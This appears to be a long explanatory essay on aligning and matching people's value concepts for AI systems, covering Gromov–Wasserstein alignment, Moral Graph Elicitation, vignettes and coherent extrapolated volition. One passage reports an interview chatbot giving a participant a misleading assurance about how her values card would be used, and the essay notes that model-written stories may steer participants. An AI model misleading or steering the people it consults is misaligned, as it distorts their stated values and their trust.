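The pairs in this table show that words can appear in similar contexts but have different meanings. One audience writes that Republicans are traitors and the other writes the same of Democrats, though both use the party names to refer to the same parties. The translation matches words that the two audiences use in similar praise or blame, so it reveals a difference in attitudes. An aggregator that treated each pair as one concept would count votes for one party's policy as votes for the other's.

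The method can identify some false disagreement, because it pairs different words that the audiences use for the same thing, but it may miss false agreement altogether. For example, "truthful" could translate to itself because both audiences write that the news should be truthful, even if one means well-sourced and the other means willing to say unpopular things.

The method also needs a lot of text. When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues added One America News Network (OANN), a smaller channel, they cut every channel's comments down to the size of OANN's collection. The share of words that translated to themselves from CNN to Fox News fell from 90.2 to 61.1 per cent, although those audiences had not changed. MSNBC's lead over Fox News shrank from 4 percentage points to less than 1. *Fringe News Networks* (2021), a follow-up that added Newsmax and Blaze TV, repeats the warning that the method needs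 a lot of data. No individual writes enough comments for this kind of analysis, so the method can compare audiences but not two participants in a consultation.

### Matching without known pairs

Anchor words assume that some meanings are already shared. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment does without them. It uses only each person's or group's judgements of how different things are from one another, and looks for the matching that best preserves those differences:

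$$\min_{\Gamma}\;\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

$D_{ij}$ measures how different items $i$ and $j$ are for the first group, $D'_{kl}$ does the same for items $k$ and $l$ in the second group, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the matching links $i$ to $k$. A matching has a low loss if pairs of items that are far apart for one group correspond to pairs that are far apart for the other.

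Consider two groups from the invented vote on "truthful", those who mean well-sourced by it and those who mean blunt. Each rates the differences between three words on a scale from 0 to 7:

| Pair of words | First group | Pair of words | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| truthful, blunt | 4 | accurate, truthful | 4 |
| truthful, kind | 6 | accurate, kind | 6 |
| blunt, kind | 7 | truthful, kind | 7 |

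If one group's "truthful" corresponds to the other's "accurate", and its "blunt" to the other's "truthful", the differences match exactly and the mismatch is 0. If "truthful" corresponds to "truthful" and "blunt" to "accurate", the mismatch is 0.44. The method correctly finds that the groups mean different things by "truthful" and use different words for the same concept, though real ratings would be much less tidy.

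The clearest results so far concern colours. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and AI models judge the similarity of 93 colours. The researchers averaged the ratings of 426 people with typical colour vision and prompted GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to rate the same colours from their computer codes. The baselines were RGB and LAB, two standard ways of describing colours with numbers. The alignment matched colours without using their names, and the researchers counted how many matches were correct. Random matching would get 1.1 per cent right.

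| Compared with typical human ratings | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB correlates with human judgements almost as well as GPT-4 does, but the method could match only 4 of its 93 colours. A high correlation may therefore mean only that two structures are broadly similar, which is a reason to be cautious about any comparison of concepts, including between languages, that reports only correlations. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* likewise found that people's visual judgements of materials matched their verbal descriptions by broad category but not item by item.

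The method can detect a real difference in perception between people. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita and colleagues report that colour structures matched across groups with typical vision but not between those groups and colour-blind participants. The study compared group averages. A full set of ratings for 93 colours requires 4,278 pairs, more than most people would complete. A consultation on 20 words would require 190 pairs, which one patient participant could rate.

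Symmetry is a more basic obstacle. Suppose two people both regard "harmless", "risky", "dangerous" and "deadly" as four evenly spaced steps. Matching each word to itself preserves the distances between words, but so does reversing the scale, which pairs one person's "harmless" with the other's "deadly". The reversed scale fits the evidence perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image values do. If five words are all equally different from one another, all 120 possible matchings preserve the distances.

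Real judgements are rarely perfectly symmetrical, but if they are nearly so, small errors can determine which matching fits best. Even without symmetry, the best matching is hard to find. Kawakita and colleagues ran 500 searches for each comparison because individual searches often stopped at a poor solution, and they kept the result with the smallest mismatch. They could check that result because they knew which colour was which, but nobody knows the correct matching for concepts like "fair" or "sacred".

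A few anchors, or pairs of terms trusted to mean the same thing to both people, would remove some of the ambiguity. If both people agree on what "deadly" means, that rules out the reversed scale. The Procrustes method starts with such pairs, but if there are fewer independent anchors than dimensions in the vectors, several rotations fit them equally well. An aggregator that uses anchors must therefore first decide which meanings people already share.

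Even the right matching doesn't prove that two people mean the same thing. *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023* says that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for people to have the same experience of colour. The same is true of concepts, since Esme and Farid might both place "fair" close to "just" and far from "greedy" but still split £300 differently.

Several newer studies extend the method, though mostly to compare people with AI models. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applies it to images of objects, and *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) applies it to emotions, which are closer to the vocabulary of AI principles. The emotion study first gave both sets of similarity scores the same distribution, so that a tendency to give higher or lower scores would not affect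 the matching. In a consultation, that step could also hide a real difference, such as one person seeing the options as nearly the same while another sees them as far apart.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) presents a faster solver for matching items between two structures. Earlier solvers work through a sequence of matching problems and start again when new items arrive. This one learns from the two structures how to compare their items, and can then place new items by solving a single, simpler problem. That would suit a consultation that keeps adding statements, but the solver still cannot distinguish between matchings that fit equally well.

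## Asking people what they mean

When several ways of matching people's concepts fit the evidence equally well, an aggregator can ask the people themselves. Few people can define their concepts, so researchers have asked them about their past choices, shown them other ways to interpret a request, and had everyone rate descriptions of the same cases.

### From an interview to a values card

Moral Graph Elicitation starts with an interview by a language model. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried the method on three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave and do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Each participant picked a question, and a chatbot built on GPT-4 asked them what ChatGPT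 should consider when answering it.

People usually reply with a goal, a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then has four ways to find out what lies behind it:

- It asks what they pay attention to when they make similar choices.
- It asks what good thing the rule is there to protect.
- It asks for a time when they lived by the value.
- It asks about someone they admire for living by it, and what that person would pay attention to.

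Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "attentional policies" for the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. The chatbot is supposed to keep only those that matter to the person for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. The chatbot should keep only the second criterion, because intimacy is part of what the person values in the friendship, while opening hours are a practical condition.

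Under this definition, a value is a set of such criteria that people often use together in one kind of choice. The chatbot presents the set as a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of the criteria, and the participant can ask for changes.

A card therefore records part of a concept's inferential role, namely what leads a person to apply it. It is less informative about the concept's extension, because two people can look for the same things and still apply the concept to different cases. Ana and Ben might both look for risks that a user has overlooked and still disagree about whether the fasting plan is harmful.

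### "Honesty" as three cards

Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the format with three cards that people might all describe as "honesty":

| Card | What the person pays attention to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Limits of the methods behind a claim, the line between fact and speculation, and evidence against their own view |
| Honest Exchange | Ways the other person could misread them, details that complete the picture, and openings for the other person to say what they know |
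| Embodied Authenticity | Bodily sensations that show whether they endorse what they are saying, and chances to speak from the heart when it feels risky |

Someone with any of these three cards would vote for "The AI should be honest", but they would want different things from an assistant when a user asks whether a business plan is any good. Someone with the first card would want it to explain how strong the evidence for its verdict is. Someone with the second would want it to find out what the user already knows and choose words the user won't mistake for encouragement. Someone with the third would want it to give an unwelcome opinion plainly.

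The third card also shows that people's values can be difficult to apply to a chatbot, which has no bodily sensations to consult. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation.

The cards illustrate the definition but don't measure how common each kind of honesty is. One person could hold all three because they are compatible, like several of the demands that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found behind requests for truth. Two people with different cards may still pick the same reply, and treating them as opponents would then create false disagreement.

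### When two cards count as one value

Before it can compare values, the system has to decide which participants hold the same one. Klingefjord and colleagues set out the procedure in an appendix:

1. The system keeps a pool of canonical cards, which is empty at the start.
2. When a participant finishes the interview, the system writes a card for them but doesn't show it immediately. It turns the card's list of criteria, without the title or summary, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then searches for canonical cards with similar embeddings, and a language model judges whether any of them could be the same value.
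3. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the canonical card and says how well it represents what they care about.
4. If the model finds no match, the new card joins the pool.

The model may treat two cards as one only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Someone told to pay attention to the criteria on one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone given the other card.
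- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The two cards are about equally detailed.
- The people who produced the cards would regard any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

Taken literally, these conditions would rarely hold for two people. But 500 participants produced 85 values, about one for every six people, so the model probably applied the conditions loosely. It also had to predict how participants would react to each other's cards. The procedure asks the newcomer how well the canonical card represents them, which is an easier question than whether the difference between the two cards is an oversight. It doesn't show the two people both cards and ask them the harder question.

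When asked about these mergers afterwards, 95 per cent of participants felt that the resulting card represented them well. If people's answers are independent, both people would feel well represented in about 90 per cent of pairs who share a card. Even those pairs may interpret the card differently, as voters do with a principle.

The outcome can depend on who comes first. Suppose the model would match Ines's idea of a fair division with both Esme's and Farid's, but would not match Esme's with Farid's. If Ines goes first, the model merges their cards into hers, and the pool contains one value. If Esme and Farid go first, the pool contains two values, and the model merges Ines's card into one of them. This can also affect which value wins.

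The search for similar cards is another source of error. Developers train most embedding models to place texts on the same topic close together, whether or not the same people would endorse them. The search may therefore pair two cards about religion whose owners want opposite things, and the language model then has to distinguish them. If the search misses a matching card, the language model cannot correct the error because it never examines that card.

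An earlier version of the project, described in the Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 design post *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, used a different test. Two differently worded values could count as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. This is the criterion of same extension, whereas the published procedure compares what people attend to. The earlier test would merge Grace's and Hugo's concepts of the sacred as long as both protect the hill, but the later one should keep them apart because Grace and Hugo attend to different things. The later test is safer for new cases, but it is more likely to separate people who would choose alike.

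### Judging which value is wiser

When two cards conflict, the collection alone doesn't determine what an assistant should do. Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants whether moving from one value to another makes a person wiser. By "wiser" they mean that someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value may clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it with other concerns. The researchers decided against choosing the most popular value because they expect people's values to improve with experience and don't want to settle for the average.

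GPT-4 writes a story about each proposed change. It picks two related cards, names something both are really about, and explains how each criterion on the first card changes. For the parenting question, one story connects the card "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator used to rely on routines and felt exhausted, then spent hours happily reading about astronomy and concluded that curiosity is a better route to achievement. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the narrator of each became wiser, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure".

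If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow, called an edge, from the old value to the new one. The edge applies only in a stated context, such as "When motivation is an issue". The cards and edges together form the moral graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, describes a stricter rule, under which the researchers discard an edge if a substantial minority thinks the change goes the other way, or if the answers are widely spread among "wiser", "less wise", "unrelated" and "unsure".

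To find the winning values in each context, the researchers use PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. In its standard form, the score $s(v)$ of card $v$ is

$$s(v)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{s(u)}{k(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of cards, $k(u)$ is the number of edges leaving card $u$, and the sum covers every card with an edge to $v$. The constant $d$, usually 0.85, sets how much of a card's score passes along its edges. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, another judges D wiser than A, and there are no other edges. The scores of B, A and D are then in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57, so D beats B by a wide margin although nobody compared the two.

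Klingefjord and colleagues say more research is needed on this assumption of transitivity. The assumption also requires participants to interpret the card in the same way. If the first participant preferred A to B under one interpretation of the card and the second preferred D to A under another, their judgements don't support ranking D above B.

### The 2023 trial

The trial, in autumn 2023, had 500 participants chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a values card. After deduplication, the final graph had 85 values and 100 edges. Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others considered wiser and one considered less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair.

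For comparison, the researchers ran two votes on Polis with 300 people each. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy, including whether people trusted the process. But these scores measure satisfaction, and people may enjoy a conversation about their own lives more than voting on strangers' statements, regardless of how well either method captures their values. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked.

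This is early work, from one country and with a model that developers have long since surpassed. In 2024 the researchers were training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes attentional policies among what it calls thick models of value, which give values an explicit structure so that an AI system can reason about them. For example, an assistant might work out that a user asking about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. The paper describes these approaches as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

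### Whether the conflicts are illusory

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts between values are illusory. One side may be repeating a slogan that conceals a different value, the two values may belong to different contexts, or a third value may balance both. When none of these applies, they leave the two values unranked, which they did about 4 per cent of the time. The share was similar in the first report, where 2 of 71 potential edges were discarded because participants disagreed about the direction.

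Some conflicts surely disappear when people are asked what they mean. A parent who values discipline and one who values curiosity may both want the child to achieve something and disagree only about how. Participants who first gave ideological answers felt as well represented by their cards as other participants did.

But the definitions remove other conflicts before anyone votes. The Meaning Alignment Institute doesn't count "white supremacy" as a value and would have the chatbot look for a relatable motive beneath it, such as "protecting my community". According to the design post, a language model writes the cards in wording that makes it easier for people with different ideologies to accept the same card. Such wording can also produce false agreement. Two opponents in an immigration dispute could both accept "protecting my community" but want an assistant to give opposite advice.

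One transcript in the paper shows how this can happen. A Christian participant began by calling abortion murder, and the interview ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users follow their religious beliefs. She approved it only for Christians, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users. She still refused, so it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

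The card doesn't contain her condition. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, since the project aims to train a model for people of all ideologies on the values it collects. A Muslim participant could sincerely accept the same card, and the graph would then record the value as shared, even though the first participant had expressly rejected it in that form. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success at finding the values beneath ideology. One transcript can't show how often people accept cards that omit their reservations.

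The researchers also showed participants cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two questions, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from other questions 38.3 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that many cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any question. The system had selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which would help bring the two rates closer together under either explanation.

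A fluent model can also steer people. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* describes the interview chatbot as double-checking that it isn't "incepting" values, or planting them in people's minds, but this means the chatbot is checking itself. The stories are a more obvious risk, because the researchers deliberately write them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. If few participants object to the direction of an edge, it may be because participants share a judgement about the values or because the story persuaded them.

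Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving half the participants a story about the opposite change, in which someone who drifts between interests and finishes nothing discovers the rewards of discipline. If a majority approved of both changes, the votes would reflect the stories more than the values.

A similar experiment could check whether people who approve the same card share a value. Researchers could ask people to choose between two replies and see whether those who approved the same card agree more often than those who approved different cards. If two people with the same card made the same choice 80 per cent of the time, and two people with different cards did so 78 per cent of the time, knowing their cards would barely help predict whether they agree. Without such a test, a high approval rate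 shows only that people recognise themselves in a card.

### Votes on short statements

Klingefjord and colleagues designed their cards partly in response to the public constitution by Huang and colleagues, for which people voted on short statements through Polis. They complain that the statements mix values with policies and vague aspirations, such as "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". They also ask whether we can assume that people who upvote the same comment hold the same value.

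The group-aware score gives vague statements an advantage. Suppose a consultation has two opinion groups. In the first, 70 per cent want an assistant to say what reliable sources support and 30 per cent want it to present all sides. In the second, the shares are 40 and 60 per cent. If 95 per cent of each group accept "The AI should be honest", because each person reads their own preference into it, the scores are as follows:

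| Statement | First group | Second group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Say what reliable sources support | 70% | 40% | 0.28 |
| Present all sides | 30% | 60% | 0.18 |

Only the vague statement passes the cut-off of 0.723 that Huang and colleagues used. A precise statement with 90 per cent support in both groups would also pass, with a score of 0.81. But where people disagree about the details, a statement that omits those details will usually score higher.

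Polis participants can expose such a disagreement by submitting the narrower statements, as long as someone thinks of them. They vote on words that other people wrote, whereas in Moral Graph Elicitation a model writes the cards and the stories. This makes the Polis vote less open to steering by a model. Polis is also cheaper to run, since the interviews and stories in Moral Graph Elicitation use about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per participant. A consultation could combine the two methods by using interviews to find different interpretations of a popular statement, then putting each interpretation to a vote.

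### Showing annotators other interpretations

Annotators may not notice that a request has more than one plausible interpretation until they see the alternatives. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lays out the decisions behind many possible answers as a tree. At each branch, the annotator sees a question with several options, each leading to further questions and eventually to complete answers.

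One example is a landlord who asks how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease. The first question is what the landlord wants, which could be the lawful procedure, an illegal eviction or a chance to vent. The next is what problems helping with that would cause. If there are any, later questions are about whether to refuse, change the subject, educate the landlord or find a harmless way to help. For requests like this, the average tree has 173 decisions and 394 answers.

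Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the trees, and the same model checks them for six properties. For example, it checks whether a step is so vague that two reasonable people would take it in different directions, whether a step assumes more than the annotator accepted by choosing the option, and whether reasonable options are missing. Ye and colleagues adjusted the checks with three experts, one each in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry. The checks then matched the experts' verdicts on new written test cases 91 per cent of the time.

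In the alignment study, five computer science graduate students each chose a request that annotators are known to disagree about. They spent about ten minutes ranking four answers, then described the ideal answer and the factors that should govern it. They then explored the tree for about 35 minutes, marking paths as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and revised their descriptions.

All five changed something. One had wanted the assistant to begin an answer about skin-whitening products with the harm they do, but now preferred that it give historical and commercial context and ask what the user wanted to explore. Another had wanted the assistant to respond to a question about whether homosexuality is a sin by asking which religious tradition the user meant, and added a neutral overview as a second ideal answer. Two kept their refusals but added a consideration or an offer of help, and the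 fifth kept the ideal answer and added three factors. Three became more confident and two became less confident. One of those two explained that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident".

A philosophy student in the same project gave the clearest account of discovering that people had interpreted a question differently. After exploring answers to "Should we fear death?", the student realised that some people were answering a question about what we ought to feel and others a question about what is rational. The student remained fully confident in the original answer but rewrote the essay to separate the two questions first.

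These results come from very few people, and everyone used the tree second, after thinking about the problem without it. Some of the revisions might have happened anyway with another 35 minutes of reflection. The tree may also steer people, since a model chose the options. One philosophy student worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", but found the tree helpful overall.

The study examined how individuals changed their minds and didn't test whether annotators came to understand one another. The trees could help annotators do that if several of them worked through the same one. If two people prefer different replies to the landlord, the first branch where they choose differently would suggest why. They may disagree about what he wants, which is a difference of belief, or agree about that and disagree about whether helping him would do harm. They would still need to find out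 whether they mean the same thing by "harm", because the options contain such words.

### Rating the same cases

Survey researchers can use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people, to compare how respondents use a rating scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked people to rate both themselves and the people in the vignettes. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how they rate the fictional people can reveal differences in how they use the scale.

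The simplest version replaces each self-rating with its position among the person's own ratings of the vignettes. If $y$ is the self-rating and $z_1$ to $z_J$ are the ratings of $J$ vignettes from lowest to highest, the new value is

$$C=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y<z_1\\ 2 & \text{if } y=z_1\\ 3 & \text{if } z_1<y<z_2\\ \ \vdots & \\ 2J+1 & \text{if } y>z_J\end{cases}$$

The same calculation works if people rate an assistant they use. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate their assistant's honesty from 1 to 5, then do the same for three fictional assistants. The first invents facts to please users, the second gives true answers but leaves out important doubts, and the third gives true answers and states the doubts.

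| | Own assistant | Invents facts | Leaves out doubts | States doubts | Recoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Ana rates her assistant higher than Ben rates his, but she considers hers only as honest as the assistant that leaves out doubts. Ben considers his more honest than that assistant but less honest than the one that states its doubts. After recoding, Ben's assistant therefore ranks above Ana's, since he gave it a lower number only because he is a stricter judge.

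King and colleagues applied the method to political efficacy, meaning how much say people have in getting their government to address issues that interest them. On the ordinary scale, respondents in China reported more say than respondents in Mexico, although Mexicans could vote their government out. The vignettes described people who lacked clean drinking water and had different amounts of political influence. When the researchers compared each self-rating with the same person's ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed. The Chinese respondents had used a lower standard for what counts as having a say.

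The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the vignettes. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each vignette as describing the same level of the same quality, apart from random error.

Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?*, using older people in England who had rated their own mental and physical functioning. If everyone understands the vignettes the same way, the perceived gap between two of them should not vary systematically between groups of people, but it did. To test response consistency, they used objective measures of functioning to estimate the standards people applied to themselves, and compared these with the standards the same people applied to the vignettes. They rejected both assumptions, although a weaker test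 did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

Vignette equivalence is the harder assumption to defend for value words. The recoding can correct for Ben's stricter standard because he and Ana rank the three assistants in the same order. But Esme and Farid would rank ways of dividing a prize between people who had done unequal work differently, because she is judging equality and he is judging desert. Adjusting for strictness could not put their ratings on one scale.

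That failure is useful for matching concepts. If people order the same cases differently, that is evidence that they may mean different things by the word, and an aggregator can ask them for their reasons. For the vote on "truthful", the vignettes could describe three assistants, one for each interpretation. The 90 supporters would rank these assistants differently, which would reveal the false agreement before anyone trained a model on the result.

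## Concepts that change as values are extrapolated

Interviews and vignettes record what people mean today. If an AI system acts on their answers for years, or in situations nobody described to them, their concepts may change in the meantime, and two people's concepts may converge or diverge. An aggregator who relies on value extrapolation therefore has to match concepts that people don't have yet.

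Suppose a hospital consults Jonas and Kira about an AI system that advises on life support. Jonas wants it to protect the soul, which he believes stays with a living body until death. Kira wants it to protect continuing consciousness. If a patient is likely to wake up, both want treatment to continue. If a patient will never regain consciousness but could live for years, Jonas still wants treatment, while Kira thinks there is nothing left to protect. If a computer simulation were conscious and remembered a dead patient's life, Kira would count it as the patient continuing, while Jonas would say the soul had gone.

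If there are no souls, a better-informed Jonas would have to reconsider what he wants to protect. Whether he and Kira would still disagree would depend on how his concept changed.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from the extrapolated wishes of humankind. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and the choice of box B his volition. In the full proposal, the AI would extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, then act where the resulting wishes agree.

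Yudkowsky describes the limits of an extrapolation with three quantities, which he calls ad hoc:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. For example, someone may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

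Concepts can change more the further a person's values are extrapolated. In another example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say how to design one, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise the educated man. Some of Fred's wishes apply without that education. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

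Yudkowsky also describes a Fred whose worldview is partly false. This Fred plans to kill Steve, supposedly to stop him hurting people but really out of hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned that such beings are a myth, so his extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve. The AI would learn this from a detailed model of Fred's mind, but the essay doesn't explain how the model would show whether a wish would persist once the person stopped believing the myth it developed alongside. The hospital would need to know the same thing about Jonas.

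### When two extrapolated wishes agree

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that have little spread or muddle and face no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He would also require more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to rule one out. Later in the essay he demotes these rules to possible features of whatever system people end up choosing.

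He suggests that people's wishes might agree more after extrapolation because some disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He doesn't mention disagreements that come from different concepts or say when wishes expressed in different terms count as the same wish.

The omission affects how the AI would count agreement. Yudkowsky imagines it reporting, with 99 per cent confidence, that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition after extrapolation. That figure is useful only if they all understand the proposition the same way. If 80 per cent of extrapolated people accepted "Protect whatever makes someone a person", they could still mean different things by "person", and their agreement could be as false as the 90 votes for "truthful".

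Measuring spread raises the same problem. Suppose the AI simulates Jonas's education ten times, and he ends up wanting to protect "the soul" in five runs and "the person" in the other five. The spread doesn't matter to the hospital if he would make the same decision about every patient in all ten runs, but it matters a lot if "the person" excludes unconscious patients. To measure spread, the AI must therefore match Jonas's possible later concepts with one another before it compares any of them with Kira's.

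An AI with detailed models of people's minds might be able to compare the futures those people would choose instead of comparing sentences. This would apply the criterion of same extension to extrapolated people and avoid some ambiguity. But the AI would still face the pointers problem, because it would have to describe each future in terms that each person's values apply to.

Extrapolating people together might also help. Yudkowsky doesn't want to work out what each person would think "alone in a padded cell", because people change through contact with others. If Jonas and Kira talked for years, they could discover which of their disputes were only about words and might develop concepts that neither has now.

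They might also remain divided. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, says it is unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions. It compares extrapolation to a deal between two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept the other's figure or a compromise, but both might agree to give an AI general rules for weighing evidence and let it find the answer. The comparison supports extrapolation where people are asking the same question. But Jonas wants to know what becomes of the soul and Kira what becomes of consciousness, so they may not share a question for the AI to answer.

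Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent, and says the AI must not force an answer. Arbital adds that the AI should leave alone any area where people's wishes don't agree. Nearly everyone would want it to stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips, so it could do that and still let people choose their own pizza toppings. If people agreed on nothing, the designers should suspect that they had defined extrapolation badly. This advice works for pizza, but it gives a hospital no guidance on life support, because both continuing and withdrawing treatment would take a side.

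### Carrying a value into a new model

An AI system's goal can also lose its meaning when the system learns. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its designers give it a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model, a problem he calls an ontological crisis.

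His solution is to translate each state of the new model back into states of the old one. Let $U(s)$ be the utility of an old state $s$, and let $\phi(s\mid s')$ be the share of a new state $s'$ that the translation assigns to $s$. The utility of the new state is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s')=\sum_{s}\phi(s\mid s')\,U(s)$$

which the paper writes as $U\circ\phi$. For an invented example, suppose an agent's old model has two states, "alive" with a utility of 1 and "dead" with a utility of 0, and its new model has three:

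| New state | Share assigned to "alive" | Share assigned to "dead" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Permanently unconscious | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| No brain activity | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.7 reflects how closely permanent unconsciousness resembles each of the old states. It is not a 70 per cent chance that the patient is alive, since the agent may know everything about the patient's condition. The formula still treats the resemblance as if it were a gamble between life and death.

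To choose the translation, de Blanc ignores the names of the states and looks only at how they behave. He also uses a translation in the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$, which need not be an exact inverse. The agent should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the situation into the old model, predicting there, and translating back. The same should work in reverse, and the two models should predict similar observations. The best pair of translations minimises

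$$\sum_x\Big[D\big(T_1^x\,\Vert\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(T_0^x\,\Vert\,\phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)\Big]+D\big(A_1\,\Vert\,A_0\phi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\Vert\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are tables of what action $x$ leads to in the old and new models, $A_0$ and $A_1$ are tables of what the agent observes in each state, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over states. (The last two terms follow the paper's explanation, because its printed formula multiplies tables whose sizes don't fit.)

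The paper tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions and then learns that it has five. In the best of ten searches, each end of the old corridor was matched to the same end of the new one, the new middle position was split about equally between the two old middle positions, and all the utility stayed at the right-hand end. This is the sensible answer, but de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

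The corridor was an easy case because its ends look different to the agent. Jonas's distinction may not show in anything that anyone can observe. Suppose his old model has two states for a patient, "has a soul" with a utility of 1 and "has no soul" with a utility of 0. The two look identical, and nothing turns one into the other. The new model has a single state, "patient". If $q$ is the share of that state assigned to "has a soul", the only part of the criterion that depends on $q$ is a multiple of

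$$-\ln q-\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q$ is one half. The method therefore gives every patient a utility of 0.5. Jonas believes that every living patient has a soul, so he might reasonably want the answer to be 1, but the method takes no account of how likely he thought each state was.

### Rescuing a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes a rule for such cases. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that the universe contains no real warmth. Yudkowsky suggests they "rescue" the value by caring about the motion of the particles as they had cared about warmth. More generally, he thinks people should by default transfer their feelings about a thing to whatever it turns out to consist of. He offers this as advice, not a prediction, and concedes that someone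 who gave up caring about warmth would be just as consistent.

A rescue sometimes requires splitting a concept. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as one thing, they would have to decide whether to value both physical processes.

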